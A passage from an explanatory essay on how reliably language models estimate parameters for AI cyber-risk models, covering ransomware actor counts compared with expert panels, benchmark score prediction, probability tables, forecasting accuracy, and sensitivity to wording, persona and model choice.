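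How close GPT-5.1 comes to the experts also depends on whether it is compared with their mean or their median. The experts' first-round mean for the number of actors at the highest level was 52, well above their second-round median of 30, which suggests that a few of them gave very high answers. GPT-5.1's first-round mean was 27, close to the experts' median but 48% below their mean. The gap matters because expected harm depends on means.

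The same holds for SaferAI's comparison. In its simulation, Sonnet 4.5's estimate of the most likely number of actors at this level was about 18, which is 41% below the experts' median and 66% below their first-round mean. The 66% figure exaggerates the gap because it compares a most likely value with a mean.

### Why close probabilities can give distant totals

Multiplying the medians in the table shows how the counts affect a total. In the rows below, every panel has the baseline chance of success (0.064) and the baseline damage ($0.8 million per success), so only the counts differ.

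| Source of the counts | Actors × attempts | Attempts per year | Successful attacks | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 × 200 | 2,000 | 128 | $0.10 billion |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 × 310 | 8,370 | 536 | $0.43 billion |
| Human experts | 30 × 400 | 12,000 | 768 | $0.61 billion |
| Opus 4.1 | 175 × 900 | 157,500 | 10,080 | $8.1 billion |

The table is an illustration, and none of the panels forecast these totals. The product of two medians is generally not the median of the product, and it can be far below the mean when a few panelists give high values for both. A capable AI would also change the chance of success and the damage. Still, the table shows how two moderate disagreements combine. Opus 4.1's two estimates are 5.8 and 2.25 times the experts', so its total is 13 times theirs and almost 19 times GPT-5.1's.

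Probabilities have a smaller effect on the total because they cannot exceed 1. The experts' baselines for the five technical steps are 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which multiply to 0.109. Even an AI that made all five steps certain to succeed would raise the attackers' overall chance only about ninefold. Disagreement on the scale that SaferAI found has a much smaller effect. If one panel's estimates are 6% lower than another's on each of the five steps, its total is 27% lower, since 0.94⁵ is 0.73. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel, but even small gaps compound if they are all in the same direction. A panel that was 15% lower on all five steps would have a total 56% lower.

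By the same arithmetic, Sonnet 4.5 could agree with the experts on probabilities and still imply less than a tenth of their increase in harm. If both its counts were 70% lower than the experts', its total would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of theirs. This is an extreme case, because 70% was the largest gap that Murray and colleagues found. The experts' longer upper tails also account for some of the difference, because they raise the experts' average harm.

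Multiplying out the counts is also a quick way to check an estimate. Murray and colleagues cite an industry tally of roughly 2,500 ransomware attacks of all kinds worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, a rate of about 10,000 a year. Opus 4.1's counts imply about that many successes a year from one method of attack on one size of firm. This might happen if criminals had a much more capable AI, but it is a far stronger claim than either count seems to be by itself.

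The multiplication also assumes that the counts don't affect each other or the other factors. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the modellers acknowledged that the risk models treat all parameters as independent. In practice, a sixfold rise in the number of gangs might prompt a stronger police response or leave each gang with fewer easy victims. A statistical model could include such links, but the modeller doubted that this would be worthwhile, because experts would also have to estimate the strength of each one.

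### A test on melting ice sheets

The third study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, from 2019, was about sea level rather than AI. A team led by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber had asked 22 specialists about the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica at four dates from 2050 to 2300, under two warming scenarios. In the higher one, the world warms by 2°C by mid-century and eventually by 5°C. Lorenz and Fritz had usable answers from 14 of the specialists and compared them with answers from panels of five personas.

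For 2050 on the higher path, both language models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, while the specialists gave 120. Lorenz and Fritz describe the models as tracking the specialists at early dates and diverging later. That is fair in absolute terms, since a gap of 55 millimetres is small beside the metre or more at stake by 2300. But the models' medians were already about half the specialists' in 2050. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was near 1.2 metres, still about half the specialists' figure, while Opus 4.1's roughly matched it. The two models' medians for that year differed by a factor of 2.6.

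Both models could have seen the 2019 results in training, but a gap of this size suggests that they were not simply repeating the published medians. The gap doesn't show that the models were wrong, because their training data run to late 2024 or early 2025 and their estimates may reflect evidence that the specialists did not have. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after 2018 to the instructions, GPT-5.1's medians fell by another 11–28%, moving further from the specialists' answers.

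### Are language models more conservative than experts?

Murray and colleagues concluded from their experiments that language models tend to agree with the more conservative human experts, meaning those whose estimates stay near the baseline. Safety engineers often use "conservative" for an estimate that errs towards overstating the danger, and in that sense a low estimate of the number of attackers is not conservative.

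The later comparisons do not support the conclusion as a general rule:

| Estimator model | Malware pilot | Ransomware counts, highest level | Sea level, higher warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | – | Lower than the experts | – |
| GPT-5.1 | Close to panel A, higher than panel B | Slightly below the experts' median | About half the experts' median |
| Opus 4.1 | Higher than both panels | Far higher than the experts | About half in 2050, close by 2300 |

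Anthropic makes both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, so knowing which company trained a model isn't enough to predict whether its estimates will be above or below the experts'. The same model can also be below the experts on one question and above them on another. In the first round of the ransomware study, Opus 4.1's mean estimate of the number of actors was 17 at the lowest capability level, compared with 22 for the experts, and 176 at the highest level, compared with 52. Opus 4.1's estimates rise more steeply than other models' as the question moves away from familiar conditions, as they also did on sea level. Scaling up every language model's estimates to correct for conservatism would make Opus 4.1's error, if it is one, much worse.

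Malcolm Murray, who led the SaferAI studies, has offered two explanations for why language models sometimes give lower figures than experts. One is that models tend to stay near the numbers they have been shown rather than extrapolate. The other is that experts are swayed by what they can easily imagine. For example, an expert who can easily picture a gang using AI to attack hundreds of firms may overestimate how many gangs will do it.

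If reluctance to extrapolate fully explained the gap, the gap should be small near the baseline and widen as the assessed model becomes more capable. Sonnet 4.5's gap in total risk did widen, but GPT-5.1's gaps in the numbers of actors and attempts hardly changed. In the first-round means, the experts' number of actors was 1.8 times GPT-5.1's at the lowest capability level and 1.9 times at the highest, while the ratio for attempts went from 1.6 to 1.7. At the lowest level, the AI can do only the easiest of the five tasks, so little extrapolation is needed, but the experts' mean was already more than double the baseline. That fits Murray's second explanation somewhat better, though it would also fit one or two experts giving high numbers throughout. A widening gap doesn't settle which explanation is right either, because it is also easier to imagine a more impressive AI doing great harm.

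Testing the two explanations separately would be more informative than making more comparisons of the same kind. To test for reluctance, researchers could show a model the early part of a series that later rose steeply and ask for the later values, using data from a period the model can't have memorised. Answers that were consistently too low would support this explanation. To test whether experts are swayed by what they can picture, researchers could give two groups of experts the same facts, then ask one group to describe a successful gang in detail before estimating and the other to list reasons why a gang might fail. A large difference between the groups' estimates would suggest that imagination was affecting them. Both explanations could be partly right.

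SaferAI's reminder to Sonnet 4.5 that AI errors slow attackers down may also have contributed. Researchers could test this by removing the reminder for Sonnet 4.5, adding it for Opus 4.1, and comparing the counts again. This would cost far less than convening another human panel.

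## How accurate are the estimates where the answer is known?

A human panel may be wrong, so agreement with one doesn't show that a language model's estimates are accurate. Researchers have also tested language models on questions with known answers, such as the scores of AI systems on security benchmarks, the entries in published probability tables, and the outcomes of news events. The models do very well at estimating benchmark scores and moderately well on the tables. On news events, the best AI forecasting systems of 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. These results support the risk estimates only to the extent that questions such as "how many gangs would use this AI?" resemble those in the tests.

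### Calibration and how to measure it

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose an estimator gives ten attacks a 20% chance of success and another ten a 70% chance, and three of the first group and six of the second succeed. The estimates were 10 percentage points too low for the first group and 10 points too high for the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group, so here it is 10 points. When predictions take many different values, researchers sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency.

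An estimator can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Nine of the twenty attacks succeeded, so an estimator that answered 45% every time would have a calibration error of zero, although it couldn't tell a promising attack from a hopeless one. The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an estimator gives every case in a group the probability *s*, and a fraction *f* of them succeed, the group's score is

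*f*(1 − *f*) + (*s* − *f*)²

The two groups in the example score 0.22 and 0.25, which average 0.235. Answering 45% every time gives a score of 0.2475. The first estimator gets the better score despite its worse calibration because its estimates partly separated the attacks that succeeded from those that failed.

### Predicting a hidden benchmark score

Lorenz and Fritz hid one published benchmark result at a time and asked the estimator model to estimate it from the rest, a method called leave-one-out. Each result is the score of an agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and use tools. Cybench had scores for 20 agents, so the estimator model saw 19 and estimated the other. CyberGym, in which agents write code that triggers real flaws in open-source software, had scores for 23. BountyBench scores detecting, exploiting and patching separately, which gives 30 results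 for ten agents. Five personas answered each question once, and Lorenz and Fritz averaged their answers.

The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the true scores, followed by the average error in percentage points. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise exactly in line with the true scores, and 0 means there is no such relation.

| Estimator model | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
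|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97 / 5.7 | 0.97 / 4.5 | 0.91 / 5.6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.95 / 6.1 | 0.98 / 4.9 | 0.93 / 4.9 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 / 6.3 | 0.97 / 4.2 | 0.94 / 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96 / 5.9 | 0.98 / 4.0 | 0.92 / 5.8 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.94 / 7.3 | 0.74 / 10.8 | 0.86 / 6.0 |
| Error of the other agents' average | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

These are good results. On Cybench, GPT-5.1's estimates miss by an average of less than two of the 40 tasks, while using the average of the other agents' scores would miss by eight. Two of the three open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, match GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but they came out after all three benchmarks, so the scores may have been in their training data. The third, Llama-4 Maverick, did much worse on Cybench, and is the only one of the five models that doesn't reason at length before answering.

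The BountyBench correlations are misleadingly high, because an estimator can get much of the correlation by predicting higher scores for patching than for detection. No agent detected more than 12.5% of the flaws, and none patched fewer than 25%. Predicting the average score for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, where the estimator has to distinguish between agents, the correlation is only about 0.71. The average error is also misleadingly low, because all ten detection scores are close to zero and predicting their average is off by only about 3 points.

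The descriptions of the agents, which Lorenz and Fritz generated automatically from developers' documents, may also have helped the estimator models. The description of Claude Code says that it is optimised for "defensive tasks such as patching vulnerabilities", and it did patch 87.5% of them. On Cybench, the description of Claude 4 Opus mentions a "higher success rate". If the panel read that sentence while estimating the model's score, it had a hint about the answer that would not be available for a risk question.

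The expected calibration errors of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 are between 1.6 and 4.1 points. To see whether chance could explain such errors, Lorenz and Fritz simulated a perfectly calibrated panel. On BountyBench and Cybench, where each score is based on 40 tasks, chance alone can produce errors of about 4 points, so these tests can't detect slight miscalibration. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, chance would rarely produce errors above 0.6 points, and all five models had errors of 2.1 to 4.5 points.

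Brier scores, where lower is better, support a similar conclusion. Across the three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored 0.129, whereas predicting the overall average for every agent would have scored 0.163. Distinguishing between agents lowered GPT-5.1's score by 0.040, and miscalibration raised it by 0.006. CyberGym supplies 95% of the task results behind these figures, so they are weak evidence about the other two benchmarks.

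On CyberGym, the estimates were furthest from the results when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. Estimating the effect of an AI more capable than any existing one requires the same kind of extrapolation.

### Hiding the names

A good estimator should do worse when it has less information. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test with the agents' names hidden, with the benchmark's description hidden, and with both hidden, which left only a list of numbers. Showing both instead of neither raised the correlations within each type of task from 0.30 to 0.71 on BountyBench, from −0.22 to 0.97 on Cybench, and from −0.40 to 0.92 on CyberGym. Nearly all the improvement came from the agents' names.

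The negative correlations of −0.22 and −0.40 are what one would expect if the models based their guesses mainly on the remaining scores, so they don't mean that the models reasoned backwards. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, and hiding a low score raises it. An estimator that always answered with that average would have a correlation of exactly −1 on Cybench or CyberGym.

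The written reasons also changed when names were included. Without them, one persona described the scores as a "rough performance ladder" with steps of 2.5 to 5 points and placed the missing agent in a gap. When given the names, the same persona reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than two recent Claude models but stronger than o3-mini, and chose a score between theirs.

So the models are accurate here mostly because they know how capable various named AI systems are. SaferAI's risk questions instead describe a hypothetical system only by the hardest task it can solve. Benchmark descriptions hardly improved the estimates in the leave-one-out test, but each description covers every agent on its benchmark, so it could not have helped the models tell those agents apart. The test therefore doesn't show how well the models reason from the content of a task.

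### Entries in published probability tables

Nafar and colleagues asked language models for the probability of an event under stated conditions, which is closer to the form of a risk parameter. They selected eighty Bayesian networks with complete tables and at most 50 nodes from bnRep, a collection of over 200 networks from academic papers.

They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when an estimated distribution matches the published one and grows as they move apart. If the published probabilities are *p*ᵢ and the estimates are *q*ᵢ, it is the sum over all states of

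*p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

If the published probability of a yes/no event is 20%, an estimate of 25% has a divergence of 0.01, an estimate of 50% has 0.28, and an estimate of 1% has 0.62. The divergence is therefore largest for estimates that nearly rule out something that does happen.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all had a lower median divergence than the strongest simple baseline, a uniform guess that gives every state the same probability. GPT-4o did best overall. When Nafar and colleagues swapped the variables' names at random, so that a question might ask how lung cancer affects the length of a building project, the models did barely better than random numbers, so their normal performance must come from what the questions are about. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the ordinary models from the same companies. All these models date from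 2024 to mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

Beating a uniform guess is a weak test, because the guess is always 50% for a yes/no event, and few analysts would put that in a risk model without thinking. Nafar and colleagues warn that passing this test doesn't make a model fit for safety-critical work. The models also failed to beat the baselines on one network, which predicts dust explosions in industrial plants and has unusually many states per node. This is only one case, but engineers build risk models for this sort of problem.

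Some networks in bnRep have probabilities estimated from data, but others use probabilities supplied by experts or artificial numbers made for a demonstration. Where experts supplied the published table, a low divergence from it means that the language model agrees with them, and these tests were supposed to provide better evidence than agreement with experts.

The estimates were most useful when combined with a little data. Nafar and colleagues drew samples from each published network and used the language model's answers as pseudocounts. With 3 to 30 samples, this gave much better tables than the data alone or the data combined with a uniform guess. Three samples combined with GPT-4o's estimates beat 30 samples without them. With 10,000 samples, the data alone did best.

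This gain comes mainly from filling gaps in the data, rather than from blending the language model's estimates with observed cases. When data are scarce, most rows of a large table have no observed cases, and the model's estimate is used there unchanged. In the other rows the estimate has little influence, because Nafar and colleagues gave it a total weight of one divided by the number of samples. With 30 samples, a single observed case in a row leaves the estimate only about 3% of the weight there.

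GPT-4o's estimates also helped the networks classify real cases, such as which passengers survived the *Titanic*. On nine datasets with ten training cases each, the estimates raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 for one type of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the full training data, the gains were no longer statistically significant.

### Forecasting real events

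Language models have improved greatly at forecasting. They are usually compared with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. On ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-4.5 once had the best Brier score of any model, at 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

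The human baseline in that comparison is old. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked mostly alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but it also makes a stronger objection, which is that forecasters see the current market price on the platform questions. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it.

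Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the old human baseline by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The two benchmarks support rough parity between the AI systems and the human forecasters on questions that resolve soon. The Metaculus result is more convincing because its human forecasts are recent.

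This is a real achievement, but three of the conditions behind it don't hold for the estimates of risk parameters. The top systems search for recent news and combine several models, while the SaferAI and Scalable Delphi panels ran on a single model working from a question sheet. Many forecasting questions also come with a market price or a long data series, but there is no market price for the success rate of ransomware gangs. Finally, the risk questions are conditional on attackers having a certain AI.

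Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

Risk models also need the effect that AI causes, which is even harder to estimate. Suppose gangs that use AI succeed twice as often as gangs that don't. The more skilled gangs may have adopted AI first, in which case the AI might have added little. Even an accurate forecast of the success rate among AI users would then give the wrong uplift. Alexander describes a way to test causal estimates with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that the institute can replay many times from the same saved position, changing one thing at a time. The replays show how often each outcome occurs under fixed conditions,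 which can't be observed directly in the real world.

### From the proxies to the target

The argument for trusting the risk estimates is that estimator models are accurate on quantities people can check and the risk parameters resemble those quantities, so the models are probably accurate on the parameters too. Risk analysts make the same inference about people when they give experts test questions with known answers and trust the better scorers more. The argument's weak point is the claimed resemblance, which is much less plausible for some parameters than for others.

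| | Hidden Cybench score | Number of gangs using an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Known values in the question | 19 scores of other agents | One estimated baseline |
| Possible answers | 0% to 100% | No upper limit |
| Likely position of the answer | Usually between known values | Above the baseline by an unknown factor |
| Main causes | The agent's skill | AI skill, criminals' choices, policing, the ransomware market |

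Predicting a benchmark score is close to interpolation. If the scores are closely spaced, an estimator that knows which two agents the missing one falls between can hardly be far off. For the number of gangs, the estimator has no such neighboring values, only the baseline, and must judge how much a new technology will change it.

The chance that an attack step succeeds is between these cases. It has a baseline and an upper limit and depends on technical skill, but it also depends on the victim's defence. Good benchmark predictions are therefore some evidence that a model estimates these probabilities well, but almost no evidence that it estimates counts well. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 predicted Cybench scores almost equally well, but at the highest capability level they put the number of actors at 27 and 175 respectively, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 2.5 or more. A model can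 do excellently in the leave-one-out test and still be badly wrong about counts, and the test doesn't show which model's counts to prefer.

Researchers could test language models on closer proxies, such as how many criminal groups took up an earlier tool within a year of its release, or how many victims gangs will list on their websites next quarter. These are open-ended counts that depend on criminals' decisions, so good results on them would support the risk estimates far more than another benchmark table would.

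### Human panels as a yardstick

The benchmark tests don't show whether 27 or 175 is more accurate. The human panel's median of 30 is evidence for 27 only if people are good at judging how much AI helps attackers, and a biology experiment gives reason to doubt that they are.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models available in summer 2025. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

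| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant effect. If the groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded without language models and four with them. A modest benefit is still possible with numbers this small, but a 27% success rate would have meant about 20 successes with language models instead of four.

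The virologists' forecasts of both success rates were the furthest off. However, they were closer than the superforecasters on the relative increase from language models. The virologists' medians imply an increase of a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The relative increase is more relevant to SaferAI's panels, which received the baseline and had to estimate only the change. Parry and colleagues also caution that the groups were small and the result noisy, so the trial is weak evidence that superforecasters are better than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate in an earlier tournament, on 38 questions about risks that had resolved by mid-2025.

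The forecasters disagreed far more about the risk itself. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The median rose only to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a later trial in which language models raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. They evidently thought a measured gain in skill carries over only partly to real harm. Using a language model to estimate real crime from a benchmark task requires the same judgement.

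People have erred in the opposite direction about AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous question in mathematics, by the end of the year. He also cites a long list of other misses compiled by the writer Benjamin Todd, but notes that some experts disagree that there is a problem.

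People can underestimate how fast AI gains abilities and also overestimate how much a given ability helps a novice in a laboratory. The second error matters more for SaferAI's parameters, because each question fixes the AI's capability level. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress will be wrong about when AI reaches that level, but they could still be right about the harm it would do there. If cybersecurity experts overestimate uplift as the forecasters in the biology trial did, their counts are too high, and GPT-5.1's lower figures might be closer to the truth. But nobody has run a similar trial with ransomware gangs, and AI can do much more of the work itself in software than at a laboratory bench.

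Lorenz and Fritz anticipate this problem by treating the human panels as a reference rather than as the truth, and they count agreement with the panels only as corroboration. Their framework would disqualify a model for failing to predict known quantities or for ignoring relevant evidence, but not for disagreeing with experts, because experts are fallible. They grant that none of their tests can deliver "final proof", which is equally true of human expert elicitation.

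This position is reasonable, but it leaves open how much weight to give corroboration. Agreement between two sources is strong evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistake, but language models learn much of what they know from what experts have written, so they may share experts' mistakes. In the biology trial, the median forecast from a panel of 77 specialists and superforecasters was 22 points too high, and a model that matched it would have had the same error.

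## How much do the answers change with wording, persona and model?

Researchers can find some weaknesses in an estimator model without comparing its answers to expert estimates or known values. They can reword a question, or change the persona or the model, and see how much the estimate changes. They can also ask several questions whose answers should be consistent, such as how often an attack succeeds and how often it fails. In the cyber risk studies, changing the persona has had the least effect. An unclear question shifted the estimate of one parameter by a factor of three, and changing the model shifted the estimate of another by a factor of six.

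### The ransom question

The question about the average ransom was unclear because SaferAI's sheet gave both the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average amount they pay ($550,000). A panelist could start from $550,000 or from the average across all victims, including those who pay nothing, which is $165,000 (0.30 × $550,000).

When Lorenz and Fritz reran the study, four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000. The human experts had started from $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz then made it explicit that the question concerned victims who pay, and asked again. These are the first-round medians:

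| Panel | Original wording, lowest capability level | Original wording, highest level | Clearer wording, lowest level | Clearer wording, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $180,000 | $220,000 | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1 | $175,000 | $575,000 | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Human experts | $550,000 | $750,000 | – | – |

With the clearer wording, all ten personas began within 6% of $550,000.

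The lower reading was reasonable, since the original question asked about all successful attacks. But the panel also estimated the chance of payment as a separate factor. If the risk model multiplies the ransom estimate by that chance, an answer of $165,000 counts the non-payers twice, and the average ransom falls to about $50,000.

An analyst who spotted the problem afterwards could have corrected GPT-5.1's answers by scaling them up, but not Opus 4.1's. GPT-5.1's median rose by 22% from the lowest level to the highest under both wordings. Opus 4.1's median more than tripled under the original wording but rose by only 74% under the clearer one, although the increases in dollars were nearly equal ($400,000 and $425,000). Scaling up its original answer for the highest level would have given $1.9 million, almost twice its answer under the clearer wording.

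The unclear wording also distorted the comparison with the experts. At the highest level, Opus 4.1's median was originally 23% below the experts' and GPT-5.1's was 71% below. With the clearer question, Opus 4.1's was 33% above and GPT-5.1's was 7% below. Opus 4.1 had originally looked like the better match because its estimates started low but rose steeply, and these two effects partly cancelled out.

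Comparing the two models would not have exposed the problem, because both gave an average first-round answer of $254,000 at the lowest level. The best clue was that one persona in each panel gave an answer about three times as high as the others. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the working text that a model produces before its answer. All five GPT-5.1 traces mentioned the inconsistency in the sheet. Opus 4.1's traces contained the multiplication, but its written rationales did not mention the inconsistency and referred only to things like "modest increases", so a reviewer who saw only those rationales could not have found the error.

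The discussion round then made Opus 4.1's estimate worse, because the one persona that had started from $550,000 moved towards the majority. That change would have lowered the panel's average from $254,000 to $194,000 if the other four had kept their answers. A second round is meant to correct individual mistakes, but most of this panel had read the question the same way. Organisers can avoid this by examining outliers before circulating a summary.

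### Smaller changes in wording and order

Lorenz and Fritz ran each version of the ransom question once. A threefold jump in four personas out of five, on two models, is too regular to be chance, but smaller effects are harder to separate from ordinary variation between runs. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) shows one way to separate them. It describes a high-stakes choice in terms of gains or of losses, with identical facts and probabilities, and puts each version to a model three times. It then compares the disagreement between versions with the disagreement among repeats of one version. The disagreement between versions was substantially larger. The models were giving advice rather than estimating a number, but the same design would suit risk parameters, and it only triples the number of calls.

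The form of the requested answer can matter too. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), a study of labour market predictions, reports that asking models for growth rates often gave unstable or exaggerated results. SaferAI asks for a parameter's new value rather than a multiplier, which looks like the safer choice, especially for counts.

The order of questions can also change the answers. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then revised the estimate after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. When Claude estimated these shares first, it put the chance that the surgeon was the doctor at 100% in all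 210 runs. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%. GPT-4o's answers also depended strongly on the order, while people's answers depended on it less.

In nearly every run, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Only a conclusion of 100% is consistent with that premise, so asking for the premises first made the conclusion fit them better but did not make the premises true. Similarly, a risk analyst who asks about the parts of an attack before the whole should expect the numbers to agree better with each other, and any error in the parts to carry through to the total.

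*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) finds that reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changes a model's answer more often when the model is uncertain. An audit in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, but a 23-point effect in GPT-5 mini. Risk parameters are not multiple-choice questions, but the summary that a mediator passes to a panel does have to list the arguments for higher and lower values in some order. Reversing that order would be an easy way to test whether it affects the panel's estimates.

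### Changing the persona or the model

Lorenz and Fritz used the ransomware study to compare the effect of persona with the effect of model. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same persona on GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 differed by 4.8 points. After discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points. The gap between models was still 4.4 points, which is unsurprising because the two models' panels never saw each other's answers.

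Some of the 2.4 points may be chance, because each persona answered each question only once per round. How much an answer varies by chance depends on the model. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was asked 30 times how likely a conclusion was and gave almost the same answer each time. An average in percentage points is also little guide to how much counts vary. The choice of model matters far more for counts, as with the estimates of 27 and 175 gangs.

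In the malware pilot, switching to five identical "superforecasters" changed GPT-5.1's estimates by an average of 3.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 1.9, but not in the same direction. The two models' estimates differed from each other by at least 7.8 points on average, because one model's were 5.0 points from the first human panel's and the other's were 12.8 points away.

*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) reports a much larger test from economics. GPT-4o answered 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as each of 2,368 personas of economic experts, and 100 times per round with no persona. The personas did not measurably improve accuracy. Their forecasts also hardly differed from one another. In a typical round, the middle half of the personas gave exactly the same forecast for the current year's inflation, while the middle half of the human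 forecasters covered a range of 0.2 percentage points.

Other studies have found that personas do affect accuracy. Iadisernia and Camassa cite an earlier replication of the equivalent American survey that used personas built from the real forecasters' careers. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the personas. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, combined personas had smaller errors than single ones, and down-to-earth roles such as an HR manager did better than speculative ones. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm, while irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered performance. That last result is a reason to be wary of long biographies like those SaferAI uses to add variety.

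Studies conflict on whether a persona improves an estimate, and the answer probably depends on the task. The evidence that personas can stand in for a varied panel is much weaker. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* tried 30 demographic and psychological descriptions and did not reproduce the variation found among people. This limits how well the spread of a persona panel's estimates can measure uncertainty, and it suggests that a team with a fixed budget should add a second and third model before a sixth persona.

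### Lower estimates for harder tasks

A more capable AI should help attackers at least as much as a less capable one, which provides another check on the estimates. Sonnet 4.5's estimates failed this check for some factors, although its prompt stated that the assessed model could also do every easier task.

Murray and colleagues suspected that this result arose either because some tasks were more relevant to the attack step than others or because their own difficulty ranking was flawed. Chance could also explain it, since each estimate is the average of only five answers.

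The pattern of the dips could help to tell these explanations apart. If the difficulty ranking is wrong, the estimates should dip at the same task for every step of the attack. If relevance is the cause, the dips should occur at different tasks for different steps, because a cryptography puzzle has more to do with encrypting files than with breaking in. Dips due to chance should disappear or move when the same questions are run again. SaferAI already has the estimates needed to test the first two explanations.

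Lorenz and Fritz's results also give some support to the suggestion that the experts' answers rose steadily because the experts saw all the tasks together. Their personas could see their own earlier answers, and under both wordings of the ransom question, every persona's first-round estimates rose at every capability level. SaferAI asked about each level in a separate prompt, but the two teams also used different models, so the comparison isn't clean. If the comparison holds up, a steadily rising series is weak evidence of knowledge, because a persona that can see its last answer can simply add something to it.

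SaferAI also ran a consistency test using both of its benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. If an AI system has known results on both, the estimator model should give about the same uplift whichever result appears in the question. Murray and colleagues report in their methodology paper that the paired estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, or within 5.73% in relative terms, and conclude that the estimator is internally consistent.

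This conclusion is a little too favourable. The two figures are consistent with each other if they refer to probabilities of around 63%, so they probably describe the attackers' resulting chance of success and not the rise above the baseline. If AI raises the chance of success at a step from 55% to 63%, a discrepancy of 3.6 points is almost half of the rise. Murray and colleagues also found that estimates moved in the right direction when they made the attackers more capable or changed the defences, which is a weaker test but one that a model must pass to be useful for this purpose.

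### Checking answers against the rules of probability

Some sets of answers have to satisfy an exact equation. Let *A* be the event that an attack succeeds and *B* the event that the victim has left a known flaw unrepaired. Suppose an estimator model, in three separate prompts, gives *B* a 40% chance, the attack a 60% chance if the flaw is there, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of success must then be

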